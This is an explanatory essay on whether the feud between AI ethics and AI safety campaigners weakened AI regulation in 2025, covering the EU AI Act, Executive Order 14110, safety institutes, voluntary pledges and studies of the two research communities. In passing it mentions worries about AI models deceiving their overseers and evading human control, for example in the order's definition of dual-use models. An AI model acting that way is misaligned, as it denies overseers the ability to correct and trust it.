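# Whether the rivalry between rights and catastrophic-risk agendas in AI policy cost both in the policy retreat of 2025

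## The two agendas and what they had won by the end of 2024

Between 2022 and 2024 two groups of researchers and campaigners pressed governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). One was concerned about the harm AI was already doing to people's rights through discrimination, surveillance and unfair decisions. Its effort is the rights agenda, which people in the field usually call AI ethics. The other feared that the most capable AI models might cause mass harm or escape human control. Its effort is the catastrophic-risk agenda, usually called AI safety. The two groups competed for attention, money and legislative priority, and from 2023 they did so publicly.

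In 2025 governments turned towards promoting AI and withdrew, delayed or narrowed safeguards that one group or the other had fought for. Whether the rivalry contributed to those losses depends partly on which safeguards the two groups had won and how firmly these were established in law.

### What each side fears and wants

Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants. The vendor trained it on records of past hires, most of them men, and it scores women lower. Nobody at the firm decided to discriminate. The women never find out why they heard nothing back, and hundreds of other employers may be using the same product. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender list more such harms: wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography,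 routine discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that underpays workers. Because of cases like these, supporters of the rights agenda want tests for bias before anyone uses a system, notice to the people it scores, and a person who can reverse its decisions.

The standard example for supporters of the catastrophic-risk agenda is a model trained on enough biology that it might guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, which until now has taken rare expertise. Supporters also worry about automated cyberattacks and about models that deceive the people meant to oversee them. They want regulators to have power over the developers of the largest models and to act before a model is released, because little can be remedied after a catastrophe.

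Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, trace the rights camp to academic work on algorithmic bias and to science and technology studies, and the catastrophic-risk camp to an older problem in control theory and to a community strongly shaped by effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good). On their account, the camps disagree mainly about how likely it is that continued progress will eventually produce autonomous systems that nobody can control. The catastrophic-risk camp expects this to happen, while the rights camp thinks the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. The camps also differ in their values, with the catastrophic-risk camp tending to count everyone, including future generations, and the rights camp attending to whoever carries the heaviest burden now. Yet both think that technology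 companies mostly fail to take their responsibilities seriously, and they support many of the same policy proposals. Bristow and colleagues regard the picture of two opposed camps as a caricature, and many people fit neither camp or belong partly to both.

The two sides quarrel partly over money. The best-known organisations on the catastrophic-risk side are non-profits such as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, and Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the latter. The best-known figures on the rights side worked mostly at universities and small institutes. They complained that funders and students were turning to speculative risks while their own field struggled for support. People on the catastrophic-risk side dispute that this imbalance exists.

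### How the rivalry became public

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The letter also asked for dedicated AI regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power, outside audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. It eventually gathered more than 30,000 signatures.

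The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, and three of that paper's authors objected within days. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell complained that the letter took questionable ideas as given and served its backers' priorities, and said that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Bender called some of its claims "unhinged". Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work the letter also cited, argued that AI well short of human level could already worsen the risks of nuclear war and climate change. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. The letter mentions propaganda and job losses before loss of control, so the dispute was more about which harms should take priority,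 and who got to decide, than about which ones it had left out.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the prize-winning computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The press release also described it as crucial to address the harms that people were already suffering, but the statement, which circulated more widely, did not mention them.

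The replies turned a difference of emphasis into an accusation that talk of AI catastrophe draws concern away from present harms (the distraction claim). *Scientific American* printed Hanna and Bender's piece in early 2024 under the title "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". The *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* went further, arguing that the image of an all-powerful machine drives nations to race for it, which suits technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. In *Nature and the Machines* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly defended the attention to existential risk against critics who wanted to push it aside. There were also attempts at a truce. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth group, published a joint letter asking for three US policies to deal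 with current and future harms together.

### What each side held

By the end of 2024, both agendas had gained something from governments. The table lists the instruments, with the hardest to undo at the top.

| Instrument | Rights agenda | Catastrophic-risk agenda | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation: the AI Act | Duties for high-risk systems | Duties for general-purpose models, with extra ones for systemic risk | European Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal |
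| US federal statutes | Older civil-rights, housing and credit laws that also cover AI | Nothing written for the purpose | Congress, normally with the president's signature |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Civil-rights guidance and reviews | Compulsory reports from developers of the largest models | Any later president |
| Guidance to US agencies | Minimum practices for the government's own AI | Little | The White House budget office |
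| Government institutes | No equivalent | US and UK AI Safety Institutes | The department in charge |
| Voluntary commitments | Little | Bletchley and Seoul pledges | Each signatory |

**The EU AI Act**, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), was the most solid gain either side held, because an EU regulation binds companies directly in every member state. The rights agenda's gains are mostly in the rules for high-risk systems, the Act's term for AI used in sensitive decisions such as hiring, credit and policing. The company that sells the hiring tool described above would have to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and build it so that a person can oversee it. The catastrophic-risk agenda's gains are in the rules for general-purpose models, which can be used for many tasks. All developers of these models must supply technical documentation.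 Developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the dangers they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model falls into that class automatically if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add others.

Undoing any of this is slow, because an amendment has to go through the same process as the Act itself. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021. According to European Sources Online's chronology, the Council, where national governments sit, settled its position in December 2022, and the Parliament did so in June 2023. The two reached a deal that December, and both had formally approved it by 21 May 2024. Each institution in the process is a veto point, a stage at which someone other than the proposer can block the change.

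The AI Act's weak point was its timetable. The EU had chosen binding rules where most governments had settled for guidelines, as Smuha observes in her *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. But the duties for general-purpose models were to apply from August 2025 and most of those for high-risk systems from August 2026, so at the end of 2024 no company yet had to comply with either set. Legislators find it easier to postpone a duty that nobody performs yet than to abolish one that people rely on, and the EU later postponed the high-risk rules. Because the two sets of duties sit in different chapters and have different dates, legislators can also change one without changing the other.

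**Executive Order 14110.** President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023. It was the main federal achievement of both agendas and a clear case of bundling, which means putting both into one instrument so that they survive or fail together. The order's two halves differed in force.

On civil rights, Biden mostly gave instructions to officials. The attorney general was to bring the heads of the federal civil-rights offices together within 90 days and report within a year on AI in sentencing, bail, parole and predictive policing. The Labor Department was to publish guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they use AI to hire. The housing department was to do the same for software that screens tenants. Biden only "encouraged" regulators of mortgages and consumer finance to consider making lenders check their models for bias. These measures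 were a plan for enforcing existing laws where AI was used, and they gave rejected applicants no new rights.

Biden's executive order also applied to private companies that developed the most capable models. The Commerce Department was to require developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. The definition covered models that could make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control by deception. Until the department wrote its own criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and to models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10²³. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. These rules required only reporting,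 so a developer that disclosed alarming test results did not need permission to release the model.

The order also led to rules for the government's own use of AI, and here the rights agenda did better. Shalanda Young, the White House budget director, issued them in March 2024 in the memorandum *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt minimum practices for any AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it. They had to assess its likely impact, test it in real conditions, have officials who had not built it review it, and keep monitoring it. The safety rules dealt with ordinary risks, such as those from AI that runs a water-treatment plant, so the catastrophic-risk agenda gained little.

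The exceptions were wide. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, and the intelligence agencies did not have to follow the practices. Young also stated that the memorandum created no rights for the public, so people wronged by an agency's software could not sue under it. The deadline fell seven weeks before a new president took office.

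That timing mattered because a president can generally revoke a predecessor's executive orders as quickly as they were issued. Presidents like these orders because they can act without waiting for Congress or an agency's rule-making procedure, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* points out. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, calls them "impermanent, absent action by Congress". Donald Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to CounselStack's copy of the US Code.

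**Statutes.** A federal statute is much harder to remove than an executive order, since both houses of Congress must pass the repeal and the president must sign it, or two thirds of each house must override a veto. By the end of 2024 Congress had passed no general law to regulate private AI companies for either agenda. The rights agenda could still rely on older statutes. The Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbid discrimination whether a person or a program does it. Congress had also passed two laws on the government's own use of AI, and Young drew on them as well as on Biden's order. One of them requires agencies to publish compliance plans every two years until 2036. The catastrophic-risk agenda had no comparable statutes, so Biden had to base the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a law about keeping the country supplied in an emergency.

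**Institutes and pledges.** Most of what remained belonged to the catastrophic-risk agenda, and most of it lacked legal force. The US Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute inside its standards agency to test advanced models and write guidelines. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts how British officials and legislators had concentrated on bias and discrimination for years. As late as 2018, a House of Lords committee judged AI's real risks to be "far more mundane" than superintelligence. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the British government founded its own AI Safety Institute and hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but it passed no law on the development of advanced models. Labour promised one when it came to power in 2024 and had not delivered it by the time Ritchie and colleagues wrote.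 Neither institute was established by statute, so ministers or department heads could rename, redirect or close it without asking a legislature.

At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration on AI safety. Four leading developers agreed there to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. A company can abandon a voluntary commitment like this by doing nothing, since there is no law to repeal, and the only penalty is embarrassment.

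At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not mitigate, according to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*. Bengio welcomed the pledge but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", Tech Monitor reported. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the companies left the thresholds for unacceptable risk to be set at the next summit, in France.

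## The argument that the rivalry cost both, and how it can be tested

Both agendas entered 2025 with safeguards that governments could withdraw, some of them overnight. Several writers had already warned that the quarrel between the camps would make this easier. Their argument has four premises:

1. From 2022 to 2024 the two camps were rivals, which means that they competed with and attacked each other and did not merely work apart.
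2. The rivalry weakened the joint demand for regulation.
3. That weakness made the policy retreat of 2025 likelier, faster or deeper.
4. Both agendas lost safeguards as a result.

Something other than their quarrel could have defeated both camps, so the fact that they quarrelled and then lost does not show that the quarrel contributed to either loss.

People who say that the rivalry hurt both camps may mean any of three things. They may mean that it caused the retreat, and that governments would have kept their safeguards if the camps had been on good terms. They may mean that governments would have retreated anyway, but that a joint defence would have limited how far they went. Or they may mean only that neither camp had allies when the retreat came.

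Anyone claiming that the rivalry caused the retreat would have to explain how a quarrel among researchers and campaigners moved the White House, the hosts of the Paris summit and the European Commission in the same year. Anyone claiming that it deepened the retreat would have to identify at least one safeguard on each side that was lost but that joint pressure would have saved. The claim that the rivalry deprived each side of allies is the easiest to establish, because it requires only a record of who defended whose safeguards. It is also the least serious, because the absence of allies matters little if they could not have changed the outcome.

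### Who has made the argument

Stix and Maas warned of this cost in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), before the quarrel became public. They described a field splitting between "near-term" and "long-term" concerns, roughly the later rights and catastrophic-risk camps. AI policy was young, and its institutions and vocabulary were not yet fixed. They feared that the split would waste the opportunity to shape it, which was already shrinking. If each group treated officials' attention as zero-sum, both would lose credibility, and officials would see a pair of interest groups instead of a body of experts. Meanwhile, the political mood might shift, or people who described AI as an arms race might organise faster. Much of this had happened by 2025, but the mood could have changed even if the field had been united, so the accuracy of the forecast does little to show whether the division mattered.

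Stix and Maas took their evidence from three earlier cases. In nanotechnology, a public dispute between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 entrenched a caricature of the field, and the field then missed a chance to press for responsible development. In genetic engineering, scientists and lawyers met at Asilomar in 1975 to set shared standards for work with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources), and their open discussion of the dangers informed policymakers. In arms control, technical and social scientists worked together in the 1950s and 1960s to oppose defences against ballistic missiles. They agreed on concrete goals, kept in contact with American officials and Soviet scientists, and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

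Three hand-picked cases are weak evidence, and Stix and Maas claim only that division "may have contributed" to the poor result in nanotechnology. They also say they assume that a united community has much more influence on policy than a divided one, which is close to the argument's second premise. Their cases are about winning rules, whereas the fight in 2025 was about keeping them. The scientists' earlier unity did not stop President George W. Bush from taking the United States out of the missile treaty in 2002 without a vote in Congress.

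As a remedy, Stix and Maas proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for an agreement on what to do among people who disagree about why. They give the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example. Such agreements are suited to urgent problems where the underlying dispute will not be settled soon. For example, both camps can support a rule against opaque systems that steer people's behaviour. The rights camp can support it because such systems manipulate people now, and the catastrophic-risk camp because a future regime might use them to make its own values permanent.

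Stix and Maas admit that such an agreement may break down when circumstances change, because the parties never settled how far it reached. It may also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. They worry most about agreements on vague principles, such as "responsible AI development", which hide the parties' differences and produce no policy at all.

After the pause letter of March 2023, the argument came to include the claim that the rivalry served interests in the technology industry. Gary Marcus, a scientist and author, had signed the letter because he wanted a coalition, although he thought it exaggerated how close human-level AI was. He complained that critics on the rights side had attacked the letter instead of looking for common ground. He thought technology libertarians could hardly have planned a better way to split the people who wanted AI developed with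 care.

A year later, Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* made the same case against the industry at greater length. It argued that companies were spending far more on lobbying than the catastrophic-risk groups, and that they benefited while the two camps bickered. As an example, it cited Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, who had urged people to attend to current problems over speculative future ones. The writer, a member of the catastrophic-risk camp, doubted that Meta cared about present harms. But the writer also conceded that both camps had supported the EU AI Act and Biden's executive order. This complicates the argument, because these were the largest gains either camp had made, and the rivalry had not stopped them from backing the same measures.

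Arnold and Toner (2024), two policy researchers at Georgetown University, gave the clearest statement of this argument before the retreat in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, published in August 2024. They wrote that both camps wanted regulation and had some influence in Washington, but that their feud had prevented a united front and was "helping clear the field for tech lobbyists". Dozens of AI bills had stalled in Congress. Arnold and Toner listed measures that each camp could support for its own reasons, including outside audits, a public system for tracking incidents, compulsory disclosure and clear liability for harm. Yet they granted that regulating AI over the industry's objections was always going to be hard, and they did not try to show that the feud had stopped any particular bill. They make a reasonable case that the camps were wasting an opportunity, but they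 do not show how large it was.

*Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win* (Goldman, 2025), published in Fortune in July 2025, describes how "accelerationists", who want companies to develop and deploy AI as fast as possible, had displaced almost everyone who worked on AI ethics and safety under Biden, from specialists in algorithmic fairness to researchers who feared extinction. Goldman mentions that these groups had often disagreed on priorities and tone, but she does not blame the disagreement for their fall. She writes about the ideology of the people now in charge, such as David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI. Her article is good evidence that both camps lost, but it does not show whether they would have lost less if they had cooperated.

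Two other diagnoses from 2025 cast doubt on the second premise. The AI Now Institute, a research group on the rights side, blames the catastrophic-risk agenda itself. It argues that in 2023 fear of extinction often drew attention away from material harms and tied governments more closely to the industry through voluntary schemes. The fight over SB 1047, a California bill on the most advanced models, then allowed opponents to present regulation as a threat to innovation. If this is right, peace between the camps would have done little for the rights agenda. Leicht, writing from the catastrophic-risk side in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* after the Paris summit of February 2025, argued that politicians had come to see AI safety as a piece of Biden-era technology regulation and punished it accordingly. Leicht suggested that the movement might even distance itself from the legislation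 people group it with. A close alliance would then have made things worse for the catastrophic-risk agenda, if Leicht's diagnosis is correct.

### What counts as a cost

The rivalry's cost to an agenda is whatever that agenda lost in the retreat but would have kept if the camps had not been rivals. Estimating it requires imagining a 2025 without the rivalry but with everything else the same, including the American election, the competition with China and the industry's money. The cost may be zero, or even negative if arguing in public won both camps more attention than they would otherwise have had. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, explains how this could happen. If the total amount of attention is fixed, one camp's gain is the other's loss, but if concern about one kind of AI risk makes people think about AI risks in general, the other camp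 gains some attention too. Häggström treats which of these is true as an empirical question.

Without the rivalry, the rights and catastrophic-risk camps might have worked separately rather than as allies. Comparing the real 2025 with one in which they fought as a single bloc therefore measures the benefit of an alliance, which may be much larger than the cost of the rivalry. Häggström favours an alliance of the two against the accelerationists, but notes that people have proposed all three ways of pairing two of the groups against the third. At a public debate in June 2023 on whether AI threatens humanity's existence, Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts on the rights side, teamed up with the accelerationist Yann LeCun against Bengio and Tegmark. As late as 2026, Hashim thought in *AI populism's safety problem* that the foundations for a durable coalition on both catastrophic and near-term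 risks looked shaky.

Whether more support would have saved a safeguard depends on the veto points. Suppose a government wants to repeal a safeguard in a chamber of 100 members, where 51 votes will block the repeal. Each camp can win 5 more votes against the repeal. The camp whose agenda includes the safeguard will certainly fight for it, but the other camp will help only if the two are not rivals.

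Suppose 42 members are sure to oppose the repeal. One camp alone would raise the total to 47 and lose, while both together would reach 52 and win, so the safeguard would be lost because of the rivalry. If only 35 members are sure, both camps together would reach no more than 45, and the safeguard would fall with or without the rivalry. If 46 or more are sure, one camp is enough. The rivalry therefore changes the outcome only when the number of sure votes is between 41 and 45. This calculation does not apply when a president revokes an executive order, because no chamber votes on it.

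The example depends on the other camp staying away because of the rivalry. If it would have stayed away anyway, because it had no staff to spare or little interest in the issue, the rivalry did no harm, even with 42 sure votes. The same example can illustrate Leicht's worry. If seeing both camps together puts off 2 of the 42, the total is only 50 and the repeal goes through.

Suppose a safeguard has 47 sure votes before an election, and one camp can save it alone by adding 5 more, for a total of 52. If the election cuts the sure votes to 42, one camp's support is no longer enough, and the safeguard fails if the rivalry keeps the two camps from backing it together. In this case neither the election nor the rivalry would have defeated the safeguard by itself, so the rivalry could deepen a retreat that it did not start.

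The argument is therefore more plausible for the EU AI Act, whose defenders can block an amendment in either of two bodies, than for Executive Order 14110. The rivalry could have contributed to the order's loss only before it was revoked, by keeping Congress from passing a statute in its place.

### Telling the explanations apart

Nobody can rerun 2025 with less rivalry between the camps to see whether the outcome changes. Political scientists study single events like this through process tracing, which means examining the sequence of events for clues that favour one explanation over another. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts the clues by how much they can prove. Failing a **hoop test** eliminates an explanation, but passing does not confirm it. Passing a **smoking-gun test** confirms an explanation, while failing only weakens it somewhat.

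Collier illustrates both with a Sherlock Holmes story about the death of a racehorse trainer. One suspect carried a possible murder weapon, which keeps him under suspicion but does not prove his guilt. Somebody also drugged the stable boy's supper, which the maid had brought from the trainer's household, so the plot must have begun there.

The claim that the rivalry helped weaken a particular safeguard must pass three hoop tests. The camps must have been in conflict before the safeguard was in danger. More support must have been able to save the safeguard at some stage. And one camp must have stayed away from that stage, or worked against the safeguard, because of the rivalry. The revocation of Order 14110 fails the second test because it had no such stage. A smoking gun would be a legislator's own record of dropping a rule because its natural supporters were fighting each other. Clegg's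 remark is much weaker evidence, what Collier calls a straw in the wind, because it shows an executive using the distraction claim but not a lawmaker acting on it.

There are three main competing explanations, and each, taken alone, would lead us to expect a different pattern. The simplest is a change of government. Fortune (2024) noted two months before Trump took office that the Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's AI orders. The second is competition between countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the claim that nations must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. The third is industry influence. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts and study this influence as regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to private benefit at the public's expense.

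| Explanation | Timing | Place | Which safeguards go first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between the camps | After public feuding, when a decision is close and one camp stays away | Worst where the feud was loudest | Those that only one camp defends |
| Change of government | Within weeks or months of a new government taking office | Only where power changed hands | Those the new leader can revoke alone and associates with the old one |
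| Competition between states | After a foreign advance or threat | In every country that thinks it is in the race, whichever party governs | Those that seem to slow leading developers; security measures survive |
| Influence of industry | After lobbying campaigns, and as costly duties are about to apply | Wherever the affected companies have access to decision-makers | Those that cost companies most; limits on the government's own use of AI matter less |

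The predictions about where the retreat would occur are the easiest to check. If only a change of government mattered, countries that kept the same government should have kept their safeguards. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, points out that the word "safety" does not appear in the G7's 2025 statement on AI and prosperity, and sees a broader shift in international discussions. The omission may be a sign of competition between states, or it may only reflect the change of government in Washington, since the United States, as a G7 member, had to accept the wording. Countries' decisions about their own laws are better evidence.

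The influence of industry is hard to separate from that of competition between states. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, companies and governments both invoke the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that dismantling safety rules will bring security through AI dominance. A minister who mentions China may fear China or may be repeating a lobbyist's argument. Private documents and meeting records would help distinguish the two more than speeches would.

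Evidence for one explanation does not always count against another, either. In a 2019 addendum, Collier credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with showing that competing explanations need not exclude each other. In the voting example, it took both the election and the rivalry to defeat the safeguard.

The fairest test of whether the rivalry harmed both camps is to compare two safeguards of the same legal kind, considered by the same decision-makers, one defended by both camps and the other by only one. Comparing an executive order with an EU regulation would mostly confirm that orders are easy to revoke. If the safeguard defended by both camps survived longer or was weakened less, that would support the rivalry explanation, although campaigners may have joined forces on the safeguards that were already easiest to defend.

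## How divided the two camps were

The argument that the rivalry hurt both camps depends on their having been rivals, and groups can be far apart without being rivals. Heart surgeons and dentists seldom write papers together, but they aren't feuding. They would become rivals if they competed for the same hospital budget and disparaged each other's work to get it. The difference matters because a truce could have helped in 2025 only if hostility was stopping each camp from defending the other's safeguards.

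### Separate literatures

The distance between the two camps is easiest to measure in research papers, because they record who works with whom. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from the proceedings of twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Most of the conferences were on machine learning or language processing, and three specialised in AI ethics or security. Roytburg and Miller kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

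The study classed papers as pure safety if they matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if they matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. It counted 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones. Its safety category is broader than the catastrophic-risk agenda, because it includes work on keeping models reliable on unfamiliar data, which engineers can do without holding any view on human extinction.

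Roytburg and Miller then mapped who had written with whom, leaving out authors with a single paper. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. The camps are of similar size, so the figure would have been closer to half if authors had ignored the divide when choosing collaborators. Chains of co-authorship between the camps were also less common than chance would predict. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected, compared with 21.5% when the researchers assigned the labels at random.

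The 83.1% figure depends heavily on how the calculation treated people with a mixed record of safety and ethics papers, who make up 51% of the authors in the network. A paper's keywords count toward the record of everyone who wrote it, so someone with a pure safety record and someone with a pure ethics record cannot have been co-authors. Every collaboration across the divide therefore involves at least one person with a mixed record. The 51% also means that about half of those who published repeatedly in this area had touched on both subjects.

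Roytburg and Miller claim that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the camps, but their detailed results give this figure for authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains linking the camps. Little of this concentration comes from the divide, because prolific authors hold most research networks together. When the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the same authors, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of these chains, less than two percentage points lower.

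Co-authorship cannot reveal what people in one camp think of the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, came closer to that by examining what papers say about the other field. They gathered 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many of them from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They sorted these 3,555 papers into four modes of engagement:

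- **radical confrontation**, which means trying to discredit the other side;
- **disengagement**, which means not dealing with the other side's positions at all;
- **compartmentalised coexistence**, in which each side acknowledges the other and carries on with its own agenda;
- **critical bridging**, in which researchers work on shared problems and are open about where they disagree.

A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. The researchers checked 272 of the scores. In all, 95.4% of the papers were classed as disengaged. Of the remaining 163, 72 were classed as coexistence, 59 as bridging and only 32 as confrontation.

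Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scoring did not check for intent. A paper on biased lending counts as disengaged if it never mentions uncontrollable AI, even if its author had no reason to bring it up. The 95.4% figure is therefore good evidence that the two camps were separate, but not that they were hostile to each other.

The small number of confrontational papers is more informative. If the camps had been fighting in their journals and proceedings, a search of this size should have found more than 32, and attacks should not have been rarer than attempts to bridge the two camps. Ethics conferences supplied 26 of the 32, including papers arguing that fears of losing control assume abilities that real systems often lack. Outright rejection was unusual even among the 163 papers that did engage. A language model recorded 1,254 positions that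 these papers took on particular risks and remedies. Only 1.4% contested the risk or remedy, while 26.3% accepted it with conditions.

Research papers are a poor guide to advocacy, though. Reviewers reward narrow contributions and tend to cut polemic. Many of those who lobbied governments were lawyers, union officials and campaign staff, who rarely publish at these conferences. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) places the quarrel on social media, at academic conferences, in preprints and the press, and in public wagers between opposing researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out social media, lobbying and funding, and they suspect that lobbying and funding may be among the main causes of confrontation. Both studies therefore omitted the places where rivalry was most likely to appear. A few people with large audiences could have persuaded politicians that the camps were enemies while thousands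 of their colleagues took no part in the quarrel.

There is some evidence that the hostility was real and predated the pause letter. Häggström quotes a November 2022 talk by Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing researcher who had just begun a year at OpenAI. Aaronson said he had recently thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant much the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Lack of contact may have contributed to the hostility. Bristow and colleagues point out that many people in the two camps had never substantively interacted, which made it easier for them to talk past one another and grow hostile.

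### What the camps told governments

Documents written for policymakers are a better proxy for advocacy than research papers. *Game changer* (Wang, 2024) analysed testimony to the US Congress and AI manifestos from 2023. The widest split was between "pro-tech" groups, which stressed innovation and economic benefits, and "pro-rights" groups, which prioritised both human rights and safety, rather than between the rights and catastrophic-risk camps. A study of the Biden years by Müller-Perron and a co-author also found two competing coalitions, one favouring minimal regulation and the other stricter controls.

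The largest collection of comments comes from early 2025, when the White House asked for views on its planned AI strategy and published 10,068 replies. For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of the replies closely and used a language model to classify the whole set. They report that the main gap was between industry, which wanted light regulation and a federal override of state laws, and civil society, which wanted accountability and protection from harm.

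Studies like these could easily miss a quarrel among supporters of regulation, because those supporters differ much more from industry than from each other. Carvão and colleagues' "civil society" category included the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned on catastrophic risk, and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, but also JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. Organisations could therefore share the category without ever having been in contact. Still, the two camps' submissions asked for broadly compatible things, and an official would have had to learn about the feud from the news.

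### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts people

The most specific charge in the feud is that existential risk distracts from other concerns about AI. If that were true, the camps would have been rivals even if neither wanted to be. *AI and the falling sky*, an academic version of the charge, argues that existential risk grabs headlines and so pushes aside other concerns, including the fair sharing of AI's risks and benefits. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* adds that focusing on present problems would suit more of the interested groups and would also help prevent the distant catastrophes.

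Chomanski, Prunkl and their co-authors (2025) observe that this kind of scepticism had received much media coverage but little rigorous examination. They name supporters of the distraction claim who agreed on little else, including Melanie Mitchell, Meta's Nick Clegg and Timnit Gebru, the founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim, with 10,800 participants in total. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

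The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group about AI as an existential threat, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group saw no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across topics.

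Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If talk of extinction distracted the public from immediate risks, people who had read about extinction should have rated those risks lower than people who had read nothing.

The table shows the effects of the existential headlines. The adjusted P value is roughly the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

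| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in average rating (β) | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
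| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

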